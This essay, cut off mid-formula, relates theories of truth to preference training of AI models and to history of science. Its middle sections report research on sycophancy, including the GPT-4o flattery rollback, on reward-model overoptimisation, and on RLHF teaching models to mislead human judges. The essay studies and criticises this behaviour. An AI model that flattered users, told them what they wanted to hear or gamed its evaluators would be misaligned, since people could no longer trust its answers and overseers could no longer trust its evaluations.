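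Some theories do make justice depend on agreement. John Rawls argued in 1971 that just principles are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. But Rawls chose that restriction because it seemed fair, so the agreement still depends on a prior moral judgement. Existing opinion has a much weaker claim to settle what is right. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would show only that "everybody has deteriorated".

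Judgements about the mass of the electron, which is about 9.109 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms, are the clearest case of judgements that only track a fact. In 1913 Robert Millikan published a measurement of the electron's charge that was about 0.6% too low, mainly because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Physicists calculated the mass from the charge and a separately measured charge-to-mass ratio, so their figure for the mass was also too low. The best-qualified judges accepted the low charge for nearly twenty years. The schema could be saved by requiring that suitable conditions include a correct value for the viscosity of air and no other sources of error, but Wright rules out this kind of "whatever it takes" clause.

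In his 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, Wright described the realist's outlook as a mixture of modesty and presumption. The realist modestly accepts that people's beliefs don't settle what is true, but presumes that people can still find out a good deal of it. Physicists' judgements about the electron fit this description well, since they are fallible but very good evidence. Harder cases, such as whether a proof that no human can follow is a proof at all, don't affect this one.

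### What the pragmatists meant

The American pragmatists tied truth more closely to human life than most realists would like. But they gave present preferences much less authority than people sometimes imply by citing them in support of the idea that truth is whatever works or whatever we agree on.

Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1878 that truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". This looks like the schema, with endless investigation as the suitable condition. But in *The Fixation of Belief*, published the year before, Peirce had rejected settling questions by what people find agreeable to reason. His example was Plato's idea that the distances between the heavenly spheres match the lengths of strings that sound harmonious together. He thought this kind of reasoning makes inquiry something like the development of taste, which follows fashion. He preferred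 a method in which something outside anyone's thinking can show that a belief is wrong.

Peirce allowed that human perversity might keep a false opinion universally accepted for as long as the species lasts. The opinion would still be false, because further investigation would have overturned it. So present agreement is only a sign of where inquiry is heading, and a survey of people who haven't investigated is hardly even a sign of that. Peirce's theory has trouble with facts that have left no trace, such as how many times Julius Caesar sneezed in the year he died. He replied that we can't be sure any question would stay unanswered if investigation went on long enough. That reply is weak for a case like this, but its weakness is no reason to treat today's preferences as the test of truth.

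William James is the most likely source of the idea that truth is what works for us. In *Pragmatism* (1907), he called the true "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He added that he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole, because a belief that suits all our experience so far may not suit what comes later. His example was Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which was expedient for centuries until it no longer fitted new experience. In another example, a man lost in the woods finds a cow-path and thinks there must be a house at the end of it. The belief is useful because it leads him to the house, and if there had been no house he would have starved, however comforting he found the belief.

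The usual objection to James is that false beliefs can be useful too, even in the long run. A woman may live happily to ninety believing that her missing brother settled abroad, when in fact he drowned. Bertrand Russell objected, more practically, in 1908 that it is much harder to find out whether a belief is useful on the whole than whether it is true. He thought it would be easier to settle whether the popes have always been infallible than to add up all the effects of thinking so. Even if James was right, a labeller who prefers one answer to another has seen only a tiny part of the effects that would make it true.

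Richard Rorty came closest to making agreement the standard for truth. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), he saw no need for truth to be more than "what our peers will, ceteris paribus, let us get away with saying". (*Ceteris paribus* means "other things being equal".) Rorty was describing how people justify claims to one another. They give reasons and their peers raise objections, whereas a labeller only clicks on the answer that looks better. For a claim about superconductors, the relevant peers are physicists, who expect to see data.

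In later essays Rorty kept a use for "true" as a warning. A belief may satisfy every audience we can find and still not be true, because a better-informed or more imaginative audience may later reject it. Critics object that he had no neutral way to say why the new audience would be better. He largely accepted this, saying that it would be better by our own standards. Rorty's view is therefore more favourable to human judgement than Peirce's, but it leaves every current verdict open to challenge, even a unanimous one.

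### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to find a standard of taste without claiming that beauty exists apart from people's feelings. He argued that some critics are better than others because they have good sense and delicate perception, have practised, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. He called these critics true judges and held that where they agree, their verdict is the standard.

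Hume illustrated delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a large cask. One says it is good except for a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good except for a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty, when someone finds an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

The key proves that the two men detected something real that everybody else had missed, but not that leather spoils a wine. That part of their verdict rests on how people with sharp palates respond, and nothing in the cask could confirm it. So even an expert's judgement of taste can combine a perception with a preference, and a test can confirm at most the perception. The bystanders laughed before the key was found, so a majority vote at that point would have gone against both men.

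Critics of Hume have worried that his standard is circular, since we may need to know which works are good in order to tell who judges well. His partial answer was that whether someone has practised or is prejudiced is a question of fact, which we can investigate without ranking any poems. Jerrold Levinson raised a different problem in 2002. If ideal critics love a difficult string quartet and you like an easy tune, it isn't obvious why you should care what they enjoy. You might expect to enjoy the quartet more once you had learned to listen to it, but that prediction could be false.

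Hume didn't extend the standard to science. He observed that theories in philosophy and science, such as those of Aristotle and Descartes, give way to later ones, while readers go on admiring poets such as Virgil for centuries. Lasting approval by good judges may be the best possible evidence that a poem is good, but good judges also approved of the Earth-centred system of astronomy for about fourteen centuries after Ptolemy, even though it was wrong.

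### What people would prefer if they knew more

Some modern philosophers have applied an idea like Hume's to what is good for a person, which they judge by what that person would want with full information and clear thinking, rather than by what the person wants now. Peter Railton gave an example in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller, feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete knowledge of his body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, and on Railton's account that is why clear liquids are good for Lonnie.

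Railton asked what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself. Someone who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia, but might well recommend one to his ignorant self. Philosophers call such theories ideal-adviser theories. Roderick Firth had proposed a similar figure for morality in 1952, an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts and has no personal interest in the outcome.

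The idea is attractive as a repair for preference training, because engineers could try to estimate what labellers would like if they were fully informed instead of asking what they like now. For questions of fact, though, this runs into a dilemma. If being "fully informed" includes knowing whether humid air is heavier than dry air, the judge who thinks it is heavier will switch to the right answer. But nobody can say which answer that is without already knowing the weights, so the preference adds nothing. If "fully informed" leaves this knowledge out, the judge may still get it wrong, as Millikan's colleagues did when they knew everything then known about the electron.

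An intermediate position would give the judge all the relevant evidence and perfect reasoning, but not the answer. Such a judge would often reach the truth, but because of the evidence and the reasoning, so a judge with quite different preferences would reach the same conclusion. Wright's second requirement reflects the same point about the schema, since a condition that guarantees the right verdict is no evidence about whether the verdict creates the fact.

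The dilemma is less damaging when the question is what to aim for. Lonnie could know everything about dehydration and still have to decide how much comfort he would give up to recover a day sooner. Another traveller with the same information might choose differently, so an informed preference does add something here. But it may still not be a reliable guide to what is good for him. David Sobel suggested in 1994 that an adviser who had experienced a far richer life might think the ordinary person's life so limited that it wasn't worth living. We could rule this out by requiring the adviser to want what is really good for the person, but then we would need to know what that was before consulting the adviser.

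Even where idealised preferences help, they depend on facts that somebody has to find in another way. Nobody could have worked out what Lonnie-Plus would recommend before doctors understood dehydration. In the early nineteenth century, many doctors bled cholera patients, who were dying from loss of fluid.

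## What happens when a model is trained against a judge who knows less

If preferences don't settle questions of fact, a judge's preference for an answer can only be evidence that the answer is true. If that evidence is weak, an obvious way to strengthen it is to ask more people. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when this succeeds, in a result now known as the jury theorem.

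### When a majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of 101 judges has the same chance p of choosing the right one, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so

P(majority right) = sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 101. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

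In Carro and colleagues' experiments on little-known scientific topics, non-experts were right only 41% of the time before they read any arguments. Someone who guessed would be right half the time, so something must be misleading a judge who does worse. For example, humid air feels heavy, so a judge may wrongly think it is denser than dry air.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge even when judges are right more often than not on average. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. They average 60%, but a majority of 101 judges will nearly always be right on the first half and wrong on the second, so it will be right only about 50% of the time overall. Questions about discoveries that contradict common beliefs probably belong in the second half.

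The theorem also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. If 101 judges all rely on the same faulty textbook, their agreement is no better evidence than the textbook itself. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out that labellers' mistakes can be correlated. Labellers may share a misconception, or the same instructions may lead them all to prefer evasive answers.

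More comparisons make a reward model reproduce such a shared error more accurately. Suppose 60% of all possible labellers would choose the wrong one of two answers. If engineers ask 100 of them, the right answer will win a majority by luck about 2% of the time. If they ask 10,000, this practically never happens, and the wrong answer's share will usually be within one percentage point of 60%. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, above the right one.

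### What selection does to the evidence

The jury theorem concerns a fixed pair of answers. Training repeatedly pushes the model toward answers that score higher, which changes the answers judges see and can make a rating much worse evidence than it was at the start.

Suppose a judge's rating of an answer is the sum of two things, how true it is and how persuasive it is. Across the answers a model might give, the two are independent and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 point for truth and 2 points for persuasiveness. If we select answers for high ratings, the share of the gain that consists of truth is

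variance of truth / (variance of truth + variance of persuasiveness) = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 1/5

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this formula for a measure that equals the real goal plus random noise. The highest-rated of 1,000 answers will typically rate about 7.2 points above average, but only about 1.4 of those points are progress on the real goal, and the rest are noise. A judge who could measure the real goal perfectly would have gained about 3.2 points on it by choosing from the same 1,000 answers.

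In this example, choosing the highest-rated answer still helps a little. If the judge can't perceive the truth at all, the rating measures only persuasiveness, and the chosen answer is on average no truer than one picked at random, however many answers the judge rates.

The result also assumes that truth and persuasiveness are independent. True accounts may be more persuasive because their parts fit together better, in which case more than a fifth of the gain is truth. But if true answers tend to be complicated and false ones neat, selection increases truth by less. With these standard deviations, a correlation below −0.5 makes the winner less true than an average answer.

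How hard the model is trained also matters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training, which gives more weight to higher-scoring answers, makes a fault more common if answers with the fault get more weight on average than answers without it. This can happen even when the faulty answers have a lower average score. Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a user's false claim half the time. Every correction scores 1 point. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is so charming that it scores 3. If training is kept light by a strong penalty for drifting from the original model (β = 2 in the RLHF training target), ideal training reduces agreement from 50% to about 45%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.5), it increases agreement to about 85%. A developer who tested only light training would wrongly conclude that harder training also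 reduces agreement.

Shapira and colleagues base their analysis on the preferences of a whole population of labellers, so collecting more labels wouldn't change the result. In their computational experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the models' behaviour in every setting they tried. But they also find that a model with firm knowledge is much less vulnerable, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false claims to begin with.

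### Over-optimised reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how far training against a reward model can go before the answers get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) replaced the human judge. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of these smaller reward models and checked its answers with the 6-billion-parameter model.

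At first both scores rose. After a while the smaller reward model's score kept rising while the judge's score fell. The team used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The judge's score followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

In both formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5 and is gone by d = 5. On the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain peaks at 37% of the value of d at which it returns to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and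 it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels led to better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better but was no more prone to over-optimisation. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

In the example with truth and persuasiveness, truth keeps rising slowly, so random noise can't explain why the judge's score fell. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that training produces answers unlike any the reward model learned from. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so it keeps giving them higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

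Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length didn't solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues treated their judge's scores as the goal, so the judge was right by definition. They acknowledge that real labels can also differ from what people actually want, and that their experiment leaves this out. Their curves therefore describe the damage training can do even when the judge never makes a mistake.

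### Sycophancy

The best-studied mistake of real judges is favoring answers that agree with their own opinions. This can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its user or judge already believes or wants to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chat assistants they tested. The assistants praised a piece of writing more if the user claimed to like it. When users questioned a correct answer, the assistants often abandoned it, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

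To see whether human preferences were to blame, the team took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic data set and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But no feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

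They then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the endorsement 45% of the time. These figures are close to a worst case, because the team had picked each endorsement from 4,096 candidates because it scored highly with a similar reward model. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

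Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Two kinds declined when Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so human preferences can't be the only cause.

Recent work places even less blame on labellers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how much answers in three preference data sets validated what the user had said. The two answers being compared most often tied on validation. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used, people chose the more validating answer 35.5% of the time and the less validating one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where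 users vote between two models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a data set with labellers from five countries.

Often the user was right, so the agreeable answer deserved to win. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less validating answer. Preference data therefore doesn't have to favor flattery, and the result depends heavily on whom developers ask and how. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also describe how a model could learn to agree too readily even from good data. If users are mostly right, labellers will mostly reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may learn that agreement itself is rewarded. This would do the most harm when a model detects that its users are wrong.

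Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. The same researchers trained a small model with AI judges whose marking instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that downplayed them.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the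 small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

This was a real product with hundreds of millions of users, so it is better evidence of practical risk than any laboratory test. But several things changed at once, so it isn't a clean experiment. The ratings also came from the people being flattered, whereas hired labellers usually judge answers to someone else's question.

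### Do people get worse at judging after RLHF?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's output. In one task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers and editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could see the text, a model's choice and its argument for that choice. In another task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

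Human judgments before and after RLHF, in per cent:

| Task and reward | All verdicts that were wrong, before | After | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions, reward model trained for this task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Text questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

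RLHF raised people's approval rate of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, judges went from somewhat useful to wrong more than half the time. By the jury theorem, adding more such judges would have made the majority wrong even more often. In a comparison run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong outputs misled people much less often.

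The experiment behind these results had serious faults, though researchers have often cited them as proof that ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They found that the reward models never received the text the questions were about. The language model received only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to work out the answer. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

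Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, this time giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at around 50%. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or fix the other two set-ups. They accept that RLHF can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

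The criticism seems right about ordinary chatbots, whose developers would normally treat it as a bug if the reward model didn't have access to the relevant text. But when a model discovers something new, we should expect the judge not to have access to the truth. The two versions of the experiment fit the selection example well, because preference training improved accuracy once the reward model had a way to tell true answers from false ones. Neither version tests the most important case for discovery, where the language model has the evidence and the judge doesn't. In the original version, usually neither had the evidence, so the language model had little chance to learn to be right.

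### Correct answers that judges mark down

A judge can also reject a correct answer because the reasoning is too hard to follow or the conclusion sounds absurd. For discovery, this may be worse than accepting a wrong answer, because someone may use the wrong answer and find the error, but people may never see a right answer that the model has been trained to stop giving.

The 95% figure from Sharma and colleagues is the most direct evidence, since true answers lost to false ones almost every time. But a reward model, not people, judged the answers, and the truths were already well known. Adding a short explanation was also enough for most of the true answers to win, but a new result in physics may not have a short explanation.

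Labellers may also mark down a good step because they doubt the system can follow through on it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better only if the car drives well enough. Suppose a risky move gains 1 point if it works and loses 1 point if it fails, while a safe move scores 0. A labeller who thinks the system will succeed 40% of the time prefers the safe move. If the system actually succeeds 70% of the time, the safe move scores 0.4 points less on average than the risky one.

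Dandekar and colleagues found that changing human labellers' beliefs about a system's ability changed their preferences. People who underrate a system will therefore tend to train it to be too cautious. But the researchers' simulations showed that labellers often do harm by assuming the system is perfect, so preferring the safe move can be sensible.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a "typicality bias", a consistent preference among labellers for familiar over novel text, which makes a model's answers less varied. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews evidence that AI judges likewise prefer text they find easy to predict. This evidence is only indirectly relevant, because a sentence with familiar wording can report an astonishing result. The same paper also points out that unlikely text is often just bad.

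*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* suggests the problem could grow as models improve. Training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to follow. When the model was also trained to convince a smaller model, people with limited time became better at checking its correct solutions.

None of these experiments trained a model on judges' verdicts about correct answers the judges couldn't follow, then counted how many of those answers disappeared. Such training would almost certainly make those answers rarer, but it is much less clear how often judges give such verdicts. Peer review of novel research may be a better guide, because experts there judge unfamiliar work.

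### Better experts, more time and fresh data

Defenders of preference training can reply that many of these experiments used poor judges. The jury theorem gives this reply some support, since raising each judge's accuracy from 40% to 60% moves a majority of 101 judges from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. OpenAI's expert testers also noticed something that ordinary users missed. But experts can also share a mistake that higher pay wouldn't correct, as physicists did when they calculated the charge of the electron using a wrong value for the viscosity of air.

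Money and effort had limited effects in Wen and colleagues' study. Judges of the text questions earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. The students judging programs spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF than on those written before it, but still made more mistakes. More time would surely have helped with the text questions, though, because the official answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit.

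Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries still missed more than half of the critical errors. They think better practice can reduce careless mistakes, but they treat people's inability to judge very hard tasks as a basic limit of RLHF.

A better view of the evidence can also help. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was being trained to grasp an object. The labellers saw only flat images, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was grasping the object. A second camera would probably have revealed the gap. Debate and critiques have a similar purpose when the evidence is an argument.

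Fresh data can correct the reward model's errors but not the judges' errors. Suppose engineers divide a training run into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that this raises the judge's final score by b × d × log k. Four stages would add about 1.4 × b × d. The value of a stays the same in this calculation, so fresh data doesn't recover what is lost to random noise.

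Developers can also correct a bias they know about. Sharma and colleagues got more truthful answers from the same reward model by adding a request for truthfulness to the conversations it scored. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Both remedies depend on knowing which way the judges are biased. Developers can learn this by testing judges on questions with known answers, but they can't check whether their judges are at 60% or 40% on a new question whose answer nobody knows.

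## Scientific theories that first conflicted with intuition

We can check experts' judgments only on questions that have since been settled. Suppose engineers in 1600 had trained a language model on the preferences of Europe's best astronomers, and nine in ten preferred an answer saying that the Earth stands still to one saying that it circles the Sun. Preference training can turn a majority into near-unanimity, so the model would probably have said almost every time that the Earth stands still. A model trained on the preferences of American geologists in 1925 would probably have similarly denied that continents move. If today's experts are wrong about something comparable, a model trained on their preferences should learn to reject the truth about that too.

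Silver and Sutton give a version of this analogy that goes back further. They suggest that an agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits living in things, and one trained 1,000 years ago might have explained it by God. An agent trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago quantum mechanics. Their example is about imitation rather than preference training, but judges' preferences would pass on many of the same beliefs. Inheriting either of the last two theories would have done much less harm than inheriting the earlier beliefs, because both theories are right about a great deal. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, and physicists still rely on quantum mechanics.

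### The moving Earth

In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns once a day and circles the Sun once a year. This explained why Mars seems to go backwards for a couple of months about every two years, when the Earth overtakes it. But if the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift against distant ones over the year, as trees seen from a moving train shift against the hills behind them. Astronomers call this shift parallax, and nobody could see any. Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for it to show.

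Graney (2011), in *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory*, describes how Tycho, the most accurate observer of the age, turned that answer into an objection. To the naked eye, a bright star looks like a small disc. Tycho measured its width as about 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), compared with 31 for the Sun. If the Earth stood still, the stars could lie just beyond Saturn, and a star that looked this wide would be about 80% as wide as the Sun. But if the Earth moved, the stars had to be nearly 7,000 times as far away as the Sun for Tycho to have missed the parallax. At that distance, the same star would have to be about 450 times as wide as the Sun (7,000 × 2/31).

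Christoph Rothmann, a German supporter of Copernicus, replied that no star was too big for an infinite God to have made. Tycho's simpler answer was his own system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. *Galileo, Ignoramus* (2021) points out that this system describes the same planetary motions as Copernicus's, and it needed neither parallax nor giant stars. *Francesco Ingoli's essay to Galileo* (2012) shows that a clerical critic of Copernicus also used Tycho's argument. According to Graney's *The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler* (2019), the Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli weighed 126 arguments for and against Copernicus as late as 1651 and considered star sizes one of the few decisive ones.

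Tycho's geometry was sound, but the stars' apparent discs were an optical illusion. The English astronomer Jeremiah Horrocks watched the Moon pass in front of the Pleiades and saw each star vanish instantly, whereas a star 2 arcminutes wide would have taken more than three minutes to disappear. Another reasonable objection was that a stone dropped from a tower on a moving Earth should land far behind it. Galileo and others worked out that the stone shares the Earth's motion. No observation, however, could have answered the objections from the Bible.

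Astronomers came to accept that the Earth orbits the Sun long before anyone measured stellar parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position caused by that orbit. Johannes Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses, and his tables of 1627 predicted the planets' positions much better than earlier ones. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained those ellipses with a law that also explained how stones fall. When Friedrich Bessel measured a star's parallax in 1838, the shift was about a hundredth of the smallest that Tycho Brahe could have detected.

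Tycho's verdict was arguably the right one for 1600. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, distinguishes accepting a theory (treating it as true) from pursuing it (working on it to see where it leads). Fischer cites the philosopher Eli Lichtenstein, who thinks the dispute over Copernicus was mainly about pursuit. Copernicus doubted that more revision would make the old Earth-centred system both simpler and more accurate, and he thought a fresh start might do better. A judge in 1600 could sensibly have said that the Earth probably stands still and that Kepler should keep working on the Copernican theory anyway. A labeller who can only choose one of two answers cannot record both opinions.

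### Drifting continents

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since drifted apart. This explained why Africa and South America seem to fit together, why distant continents have similar fossils and rocks, and why some places show signs of climates that don't suit their present position. Many geologists attributed the similar fossils to animals crossing land that later sank. But gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material, so a continent can't simply sink to become ocean floor. Wegener's theory accounted for the ancient connections without sunken land.

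Geologists asked what force could move continents, and Wegener had no good answer. The US Geological Survey calls this a "fatal weakness" in his theory. Wegener had suggested that the continents plough through the ocean floor, and the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly objected that this was physically impossible. Wegener had also estimated that Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres.

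The historian of science Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, says the usual story that geologists rejected drift for lack of a mechanism is "false", because they debated several. Reginald Daly of Harvard thought continents might slide downhill over a glassy layer, and the Irish physicist John Joly thought heat from radioactivity might periodically melt the rock beneath them. In Britain, Arthur Holmes proposed that the same heat drives slow currents in the rock below that carry the continents along. This is close to the modern explanation, and many geologists then thought Holmes had found the cause. Jeffreys was right to reject Wegener's mechanism, but its failure wasn't evidence that continents stay still. Geologists accepted that ice ages had happened long before they agreed on what caused them.

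Oreskes traces American geologists' hostility to continental drift mostly to their ideas about method. They believed in collecting observations first and weighing several explanations against them, and they thought Wegener had started with a theory and gone looking for support. Many also believed they could study the past only by assuming that it worked like the present. They used fossils of tropical animals, for example, to infer where the tropics had been, an inference that would be less safe if continents had moved and rearranged the oceans. Drift also conflicted with a model of how the crust floats, which had predicted gravity across the United States very accurately.

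In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium in New York on continental drift. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* says the symposium cemented the consensus against Wegener in North America. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, arguing that Americans had already discussed drift extensively and that the papers against Wegener did not justify rejecting every version of the theory. By 1933 American geologists had a rival explanation, in which narrow land bridges rose between the continents and later sank. Oreskes calls this explanation ad hoc, because the only evidence for the bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain.

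Geologists' opinions on continental drift varied by region. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes that few North American geologists studied the Southern Hemisphere, where some of the best evidence was. Alexander du Toit, who published a long defence of drift in 1937, worked in South Africa. A reward model trained on the judgments of geologists in Johannesburg might have learned a different answer from one trained on the judgments of geologists in New York, even though both groups were experts.

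The new evidence came largely from the sea floor. According to the USGS, researchers in 1947 found far less sediment on the Atlantic floor than an ancient ocean should have collected. Around 1960 the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Geophysicists also knew that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time and that cooling lava records its direction. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, combined these ideas to predict that if the sea floor spreads, each reversal should leave a pair of magnetic stripes, one on either side of the ridge. By 1966 the data had confirmed this, and drilling from 1968 showed that the rock gets older with distance from the ridge.

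According to *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology*, geologists changed their minds about continental drift almost overnight in the mid-1960s. The physicist Max Planck said that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Geologists switched too quickly for deaths to explain the change, so persuasion must have won over many opponents. But *The shifting fortunes of drift*, in Times Higher Education, mentions later critics who still cited Jeffreys to argue against currents in the Earth's mantle.

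The US Navy paid for much of the sea-floor research for military reasons, so collecting the evidence didn't depend on geologists finding continental drift plausible. An AI system that chose its own measurements, and had been trained to believe that drift was nonsense, might never have surveyed the mid-ocean ridges.

### Entangled particles

In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen pointed out a strange consequence of quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light that physicists had worked out about ten years earlier. Two particles that have interacted can stay linked, so that measuring one lets a physicist predict with certainty the result of the matching measurement on the other, however far apart they are. The three physicists assumed that measuring one particle can't instantly change a distant one, which meant the distant particle must have had the predicted property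 all along. Quantum mechanics describes no such property, so they concluded that the theory was incomplete. Erwin Schrödinger named the link entanglement later that year.

This time most experts sided with the counterintuitive theory, and Einstein, who disagreed, turned out to be wrong about a key assumption. Niels Bohr replied to him within months, and most physicists went back to using quantum mechanics, which worked extremely well. Many also believed that the mathematician John von Neumann had proved in 1932 that particles can't carry hidden properties. Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, published a serious objection to the proof in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed until John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, raised much the same objection in the 1960s.

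Einstein's objection was reasonable, and for nearly thirty years nobody knew how to test it. Bell found a way in 1964. In a version that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969, two linked particles fly to separate detectors. Each detector has two settings, and every measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry ready-made answers, A₁ and A₂ for the settings of the first detector and B₁ and B₂ for those of the second. Then

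A₁ × (B₁ + B₂) + A₂ × (B₁ − B₂)

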